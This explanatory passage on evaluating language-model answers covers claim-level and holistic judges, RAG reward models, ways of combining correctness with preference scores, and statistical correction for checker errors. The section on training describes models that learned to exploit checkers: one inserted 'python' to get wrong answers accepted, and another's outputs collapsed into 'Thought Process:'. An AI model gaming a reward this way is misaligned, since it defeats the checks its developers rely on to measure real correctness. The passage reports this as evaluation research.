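Flagging every sentence would score about 0.22. Most of the improvement came from judging each sentence separately. Distinguishing whether a sentence was supported from whether it was true added only a little. Even the best model missed many wrong sentences or flagged many correct ones, so its judgments can't replace a reference answer where one exists.

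### Comparing claim-level and whole-answer judging

Splitting an answer takes more text and sometimes more calls to a model, so it should improve the verdict enough to justify the extra computation. Zhang (2026) tested whether it does in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, using prompts of similar detail. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate in a single call, and marked the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported.

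Zhang compared four designs. The first split the candidate into claims and checked each against the reference. The second judged the candidate as a whole, using a list of criteria. The third split the reference and checked whether the candidate covered each part, and the fourth split both.

The test used 400 candidate answers from each of three datasets. Half were exact copies of the reference. For TruthfulQA, the others were misconceptions. For ASQA and QAMPARI, whose questions have several answers, the others gave only half of the accepted answers. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy and, for ASQA, the average number of tokens per call.

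| Design | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Tokens on ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% | 475 |
| Judge the whole answer | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% | 410 |
| Split the reference | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% | 526 |
| Split both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% | 701 |

Splitting the candidate into claims worked well for misconceptions, which contradict the reference, but poorly for omissions, because a list of the candidate's claims doesn't show what is missing. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, compared with 87% when it split the reference. Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite showed the same pattern. Asking explicitly for completeness did not close the gap between splitting the candidate and judging it whole.

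The advantage of splitting the reference depends on whether the labels require a complete answer. Zhang marked 60 of the candidates by hand and accepted some ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. By those labels, splitting the candidate did slightly better than judging the whole answer, and splitting the reference came last. One person's labels for 60 answers can't establish a general ranking of the methods, but they show that much of the difference comes from a strict rule about completeness.

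The experiment tests a judge that is given a reference answer, not a full system such as SAFE that searches for evidence on each claim. For the Berlin question, splitting the reference into claims doesn't help, because "1989" contains only one fact. Splitting the candidate answer is useful if someone also wants to check whether the surrounding explanation is true.

### Reward models for answers based on documents

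In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. General reward models can take these documents as part of the prompt, but they are rarely trained to check an answer against the documents. Several projects have built training data or tests for this kind of checking. Their reward models give one score to the whole answer and do not list its claims.

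**RAG-Reward** is a collection of 35,000 preference pairs. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini compare two answers on four criteria: unsupported content, completeness, verbosity and citation of sources. The prompt gave more weight to the first two, so a faithful answer could win despite being wordy. Answers were supposed to follow the documents even when these contradicted what a model had learned in training, so the unsupported content criterion measures whether the documents support an answer rather than whether it is true.

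An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs chose the preferred answer 84.3% of the time, and 81.4% of the time for questions. The best existing reward model in the comparison reached 75.9% overall. But o3-mini labelled both the training and test pairs, which gives the trained model an advantage. People agreed with o3-mini on 81% of 300 sampled pairs.

*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) turns an ordinary question-answering dataset into preference pairs. It uses questions and web passages from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset. Several language models answered each question, and another model labelled the answers. The preferred answer had to address the question and agree with the passages, while the rejected one either missed the question or stated something the passages did not support. If the passages lacked the answer, the preferred response said so.

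The method reduced the preference for wordy answers, even though it has no separate rule about length. Coman and colleagues trained models on just 4,000 pairs and tested them on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the better answer.

| Reward model | Faithful to the documents | Concise | Declines when documents lack the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
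| InternLM2-7B | 71.2% | 16.1% | 12.4% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 76.8% | 43.5% | 23.2% | 59.7% |
| RAGferee-24B | 87.2% | 76.5% | 81.6% | 75.2% |

The first two columns cover only questions, while the overall figure also includes summaries. InternLM2-7B, a general reward model, chose the wordier answer about five out of six times. RAGferee's advantage came largely from having the documents in training. Without them, the 24B model's overall accuracy was only 56.9%.

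**RAG-RewardBench** (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 1,485 answer pairs that cover general helpfulness and safety, reasoning across documents, citations, declining to answer, and conflicts between documents. Four language models scored the answers. The best of the 45 reward models tested chose the preferred answer 78.3% of the time.

For the conflict pairs, the researchers added documents with false information, and the preferred answer states the true fact. These pairs therefore test truth as well as support. No part of the test measures verbosity separately, although the citation pairs penalize excessive citations.

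RAGferee's models did worse than general reward models on this test, scoring between 59.2% and 63.1%. When Coman and colleagues removed the documents from the test, the general models lost only about 4 points and the RAGferee models improved, the 24B one from 61.5% to 67.9%. They conclude that the test mostly measures general preferences. The RAGferee models may also have scored lower because they are trained to follow the documents, which can be the wrong choice when some of them are false.

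RAG-Reward's and RAGferee's criteria would favour answer C over answer A if the article provided misdated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991. The swap test for judges also works here, with documents in place of references. It scores the same answers with a correct document, with an altered one and with none. If C overtakes A only with the altered document, the model's score reflects whether the document supports the answer.

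## Combining correctness with preference and reporting the error

Getting answers that are both correct and appealing requires choosing how to combine the checker's verdict with the reward model's score. Checkers make mistakes too, so the resulting figures need an error estimate.

### Three ways to combine the scores

**A weighted sum** adds a bonus for correctness to the reward score:

Total = reward score + w × correctness

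Correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and w is the size of the bonus. With the invented reward scores for the Berlin question, the totals are:

| | Correct? | Reward score | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| C | No | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| E | No | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A | Yes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| D | No | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

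With a bonus of 0.5, the wrong answer C still beats A, because C started 0.7 points ahead. A bonus above 0.7 fixes this question, but another question or another reward model may need a larger one. Rescaling each question's reward scores to run from 0 to 1 means that no wrong answer can lead a correct one by more than 1, so any bonus above 1 ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. But this gives the same order as sorting by correctness first and then by reward score, which needs no rescaling or bonus.

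**Separate reporting** gives correctness and preference as two scores. If one system answers A and another answers C, the report would show that only the first is correct and that the reward model gives the second a 67% chance of being preferred. Readers then have to decide for themselves which system is better. Over many questions, it helps to compare preference only on questions that both systems answered correctly. Otherwise the preference figure partly measures how attractive a system's wrong answers are.

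**Correctness first** removes every answer the checker rejects and ranks the rest by reward score. This leaves B first and A second. If the language model had not generated B, best-of-n selection would now return A instead of C. If the checker rejects every answer, the method should report "no correct answer" rather than return the wrong answer with the highest reward score.

Ranking by correctness first, then by preference, is the best default for choosing among answers to questions with references. It doesn't work for new questions without reference answers, and it depends heavily on the checker. An exact-match rule would remove B and keep only A. A checker that mistakenly accepted C would produce the order B, C, A, because answers that pass the check are ranked only by preference, even if they are wrong.

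### Rewarding brevity among correct answers

Someone who wants short answers can instead rank the accepted answers by length, which puts A ahead of B. Unlike a length penalty on every reward score, this ranking cannot put the short wrong answer E first.

Developers have used the same idea to train reasoning models, which often write far more than a problem needs. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, give each correct answer a length reward:

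Length reward = δ + α(1 − δ) × (ℓmax − ℓ) / (ℓmax − ℓmin)

Here ℓ is the answer's length, and ℓmax and ℓmin are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct answers to the same question. The setting δ is the minimum reward for a correct answer, and α controls how much brevity adds to the reward. Incorrect answers get 0. With α = 1 and δ = 0.5, A would get 1, B would get 0.5, and the other three candidates would get 0.

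On a set of Olympiad problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.6% in accuracy while its output became 46.3% shorter. These changes can't be attributed to the length reward alone, because Han and colleagues also cut some of the model's reasoning short during training and made it answer immediately.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, rewarded brevity only on problems that the model usually solves. Average output fell by about 26%, and accuracy stayed close to its original level. When they also lowered the maximum answer length during training from 8,192 tokens to 4,096, accuracy dropped from 62.8% to 60.8%. Lowering the limit alone reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the length reward probably caused most of the loss.

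Such a reward can lead training to discourage correct answers. A common training method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three incorrect answers. After a length penalty, the correct answers receive 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the incorrect ones receive 0. The average is 0.255, so training discourages the longest correct answer, which received 0.2. The penalty changes that answer's adjusted score, which measures how far it is above or below the average, from 1 to −0.17.

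Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, proves when this happens for a simple rule that gives 1 to the shorter half of the correct answers, 0.5 to the longer half and 0 to incorrect answers. If a share p of the group is correct, the average reward is 0.75p. A longer correct answer scores below that average when 0.5 < 0.75p, so more than two thirds of the group must be correct, or at least 11 answers in a group of 16. The model therefore learns to avoid long correct answers on the questions it most often answers correctly.

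In Vollmer's training run, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 43.9% to 34.3% as more groups passed the threshold. The remedy is one line of code that replaces a correct answer's negative adjusted score with zero. Vollmer used it in later runs but did not repeat the failed run, so only a proof and a single run support the link between the threshold and the drop in accuracy. *SmartThinker* (2026) also describes this fault in fixed length rewards, and *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply mixing a length penalty with a correctness reward often makes models perform worse.

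None of this affects the ranking of finished answers.

### Testing the checker on human marks

To find out how often a checker is wrong, people have to mark some of the same answers:

1. Divide the answers by system and by length, and draw a random sample from each group. A sample of only rejected or disputed answers would give misleading error rates.
2. Hide the system's name and the checker's verdict from the markers.
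3. Have two people apply the written marking rule to each answer, and a third settle disagreements.
4. Among the answers that people marked wrong, count how many the checker accepted. Among those they marked correct, count how many it rejected. Keep separate counts for short and long answers.

If the error rates are to describe the ground truth and not just the reference answers, the markers have to look up the facts.

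Suppose that people keep marking until they have 100 correct and 100 wrong answers of each length, with these invented results:

| | Short answers | Long answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 10 of 200 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 14 of 200 |
| Agreement with people | 96.5% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Scott's π | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

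This checker accepts long wrong answers six times as often as short wrong ones, a difference that doesn't show in its high overall π of 0.88, which allows for chance agreement.

Even 100 wrong answers give only a rough error rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.6% to 7% for 2 errors out of 100, and about 7% to 20% for 12 out of 100. With only 20 wrong answers of each length, a test could easily miss the difference between a 2% and a 12% error rate.

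### Correcting the share of accepted answers

Once the error rates are available, they can turn the share of accepted answers into an estimate of true accuracy. Let a be the true accuracy, p the share of answers the checker accepts, FA the false acceptance rate and FR the false rejection rate. The accepted answers consist of the correct ones that the checker did not reject and the wrong ones that it let through:

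p = a(1 − FR) + (1 − a)FA

Collecting the terms with a gives p − FA = a(1 − FA − FR), so:

a = (p − FA) / (1 − FA − FR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where researchers use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that grade answers.

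The uncorrected share of answers the judge accepts can be higher or lower than the system's true accuracy. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the share is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. This happens because a more accurate system gives the judge fewer wrong answers to accept by mistake and more correct ones to reject.

Now suppose that a terse system and a wordy one each answer 1,000 questions, and that the checker's error rates are the ones in the table above:

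| | Terse system | Wordy system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 70% | 72% |
| False acceptance rate | 2% | 12% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 5% |
| Calculation | (0.70 − 0.02) / 0.93 | (0.72 − 0.12) / 0.83 |
| Corrected accuracy | 73.1% | 72.3% |

The wordy system leads by 2 points before the correction and trails by 0.8 points after it. The checker accepted about 33 of the wordy system's wrong answers and about 5 of the terse system's.

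Using the same error rates for both systems would miss this. The overall false acceptance rate is 7%, which gives 71.6% for the terse system and 73.9% for the wordy one. The wordy system's lead grows from 2 points to 2.3, and the extra calculation makes the wrong ranking look more trustworthy. If a system writes both short and long answers, each length needs its own correction. The overall accuracy is the average of the two results, weighted by the number of answers of each length.

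Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, four methods gave these estimates:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
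| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave an estimate much further from the truth than the raw verdicts, with an interval too narrow to include the true value. Separate correction removed this false precision, but its interval was too wide to be useful.

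PPI++, a method from 2023, starts from the share of correct answers in each model's human-marked sample. It then adjusts that share by the difference between the judge's acceptance rate on all the answers and its rate on the sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment gets little weight and the estimate depends mostly on the human marks. PPI++ was the only one of the four methods to put the better model ahead, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

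This judge was exceptionally weak. Statisticians summarise a checker's accuracy with Youden's J, which is 1 − FA − FR, the denominator of the correction. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The invented checker above has a J of 0.93 for short answers and 0.83 for long ones, so its corrections are much more stable.

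However, a shared correction can be wrong even when the difference in J is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### How certain is the corrected ranking?

A corrected accuracy has two sources of random error: the limited number of test answers and the limited number of human marks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula that covers both. Its approximate form for the variance, the square of the standard error, is:

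Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × FA(1 − FA)/m₀ + a² × FR(1 − FR)/m₁] / (1 − FA − FR)²

n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that people marked. A low J increases the uncertainty because it makes the denominator small. With 1,000 test answers and 200 separate human marks for each system, the terse system scores 73.1% plus or minus 4.6 points and the wordy one 72.3% plus or minus 5.4.

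The terse system leads by 0.8 points, plus or minus 7.1 if the errors in the two estimates are independent. The correction therefore removes the apparent evidence for the wordy system but does not show that the terse one is better. When both systems answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can narrow the interval.

Adding test answers narrows the interval only up to a point, because the uncertainty from the human marks remains. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Even with unlimited test answers, getting an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 human marks. They suggest starting with about 10 correct and 10 wrong answers, then marking more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

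With few human marks, the estimated error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits them to a range. The method uses a small set of answers with both human and judge marks and a large set with judge marks only. It then finds the accuracy and the two error rates within that range that together make all the observed marks most probable.

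The bounds come from the human marks. If the judge accepted 12 of 100 wrong answers, the default 75% interval would put its false acceptance rate between roughly 9% and 17%. An interval at this level will sometimes exclude the true rate. The bounds tighten as people mark more answers.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, bounding the error rates reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. A second version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and sets bounds for each group, since judges tend to make more mistakes when less confident. It reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when human marks were scarce.

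The method accepts some bias in exchange for less random error. If fixed bounds exclude the true rate, having the judge mark more answers doesn't remove the bias, so a method without bounds eventually does better. Shen and colleagues did not test their method on factual question answering. It still requires separate estimates of the error rates for a terse and a wordy system.

### When the score trains a model

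A checker's mistakes do more damage when its verdicts are used to train a language model, because the model can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. The survey by Gupta and Joshi therefore distinguishes random mistakes from those a model can learn to trigger.

Random mistakes in the rewards mostly slow learning down. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were right. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, and slower learning can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

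Training can ruin a model if the checker makes a mistake that the model can reliably trigger. In a controlled experiment, training with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another study, a judge tended to accept text that only began like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". The trigger has to be easy to find and dependable. One that worked only half the time did not come to dominate the model's outputs.

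Length could be such a trigger. The invented checker rewards long wrong answers six times as often as short wrong ones, so training on its verdicts might lengthen answers without making them more accurate. Error rates measured before training would also become less accurate as the model's style changed.

Adding a reward model's scores to a checker's verdicts does not always help. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, compares two versions of a model on school mathematics problems. One version received a fixed reward for each correct answer, and the other received a weighted sum of that reward and a reward model's score. The fixed reward alone gave better results on the mathematics test. Adding the scores made the results noisier, especially the average across other tests.

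*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) also found simple blending unstable, but a version of the correctness-first approach worked. Its method rescales the reward model's scores separately for accepted and rejected answers, so that accepted answers earn close to 1 and rejected ones close to 0. If the scores can move a reward by at most 0.05 in either direction, B earns 1.05, A 0.95, C 0.05, E about 0.01 and D −0.05, so C can no longer overtake A.

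The table shows test scores for a 4-billion-parameter model that they trained on problems with easily checked answers:

| Reward used in training | Easily checked tests | Tests that are hard to check by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Text rules only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Both, in separate bands | 62.0 | 66.3 |

Part of the improvement came from giving extra weight to questions where the reward scores varied most. Without this weighting, the combined method scored 60.8 on the easily checked tests, still ahead of the rules alone. Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. One likely reason is that the model learns nothing from the rules when they reject every answer to a question. The reward model's scores can also partly compensate when the rules reject correct answers.

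*Tulu 3* used different models and data from Tao and colleagues, so their results are not directly comparable. But both sets of results are evidence against adding raw reward scores to a correctness reward.

### What a report should state

Fiedler and Gupta and Joshi both recommend items to report. Together with the problems above, they suggest this list for scores on questions with reference answers:

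1. The marking rule, including how it treats hedged answers and false detail, and the date on which someone last checked the references.
2. The checker's name and version, its full prompt or rules, and how it extracts the final answer. Answers on which it crashed or gave no verdict need their own count.
3. The reward model's name and version, and any length correction.
4. How the report combines correctness and preference, with the separate figures alongside any combined score.
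5. How many answers people marked, how they drew the sample, how often they agreed with one another, and whether they looked up the facts.
6. False acceptance and false rejection rates for each system, and for short and long answers, with confidence intervals.
7. The share of answers accepted and the corrected accuracy, with the correction method and whether the systems share error rates. The interval should come with a note on which sources of uncertainty it covers.
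8. The average answer length and the share of questions each system declined to answer.
9. For a model trained on the checker's verdicts, the checker's error rates on that model's answers at the start and end of training, and final results from a different grader.

If the checker turns out to be poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the correction that gives the most favourable result. For the terse and wordy systems, a fair claim would be that their corrected accuracies are 73.1% and 72.3% and that the data can't show which is more accurate.
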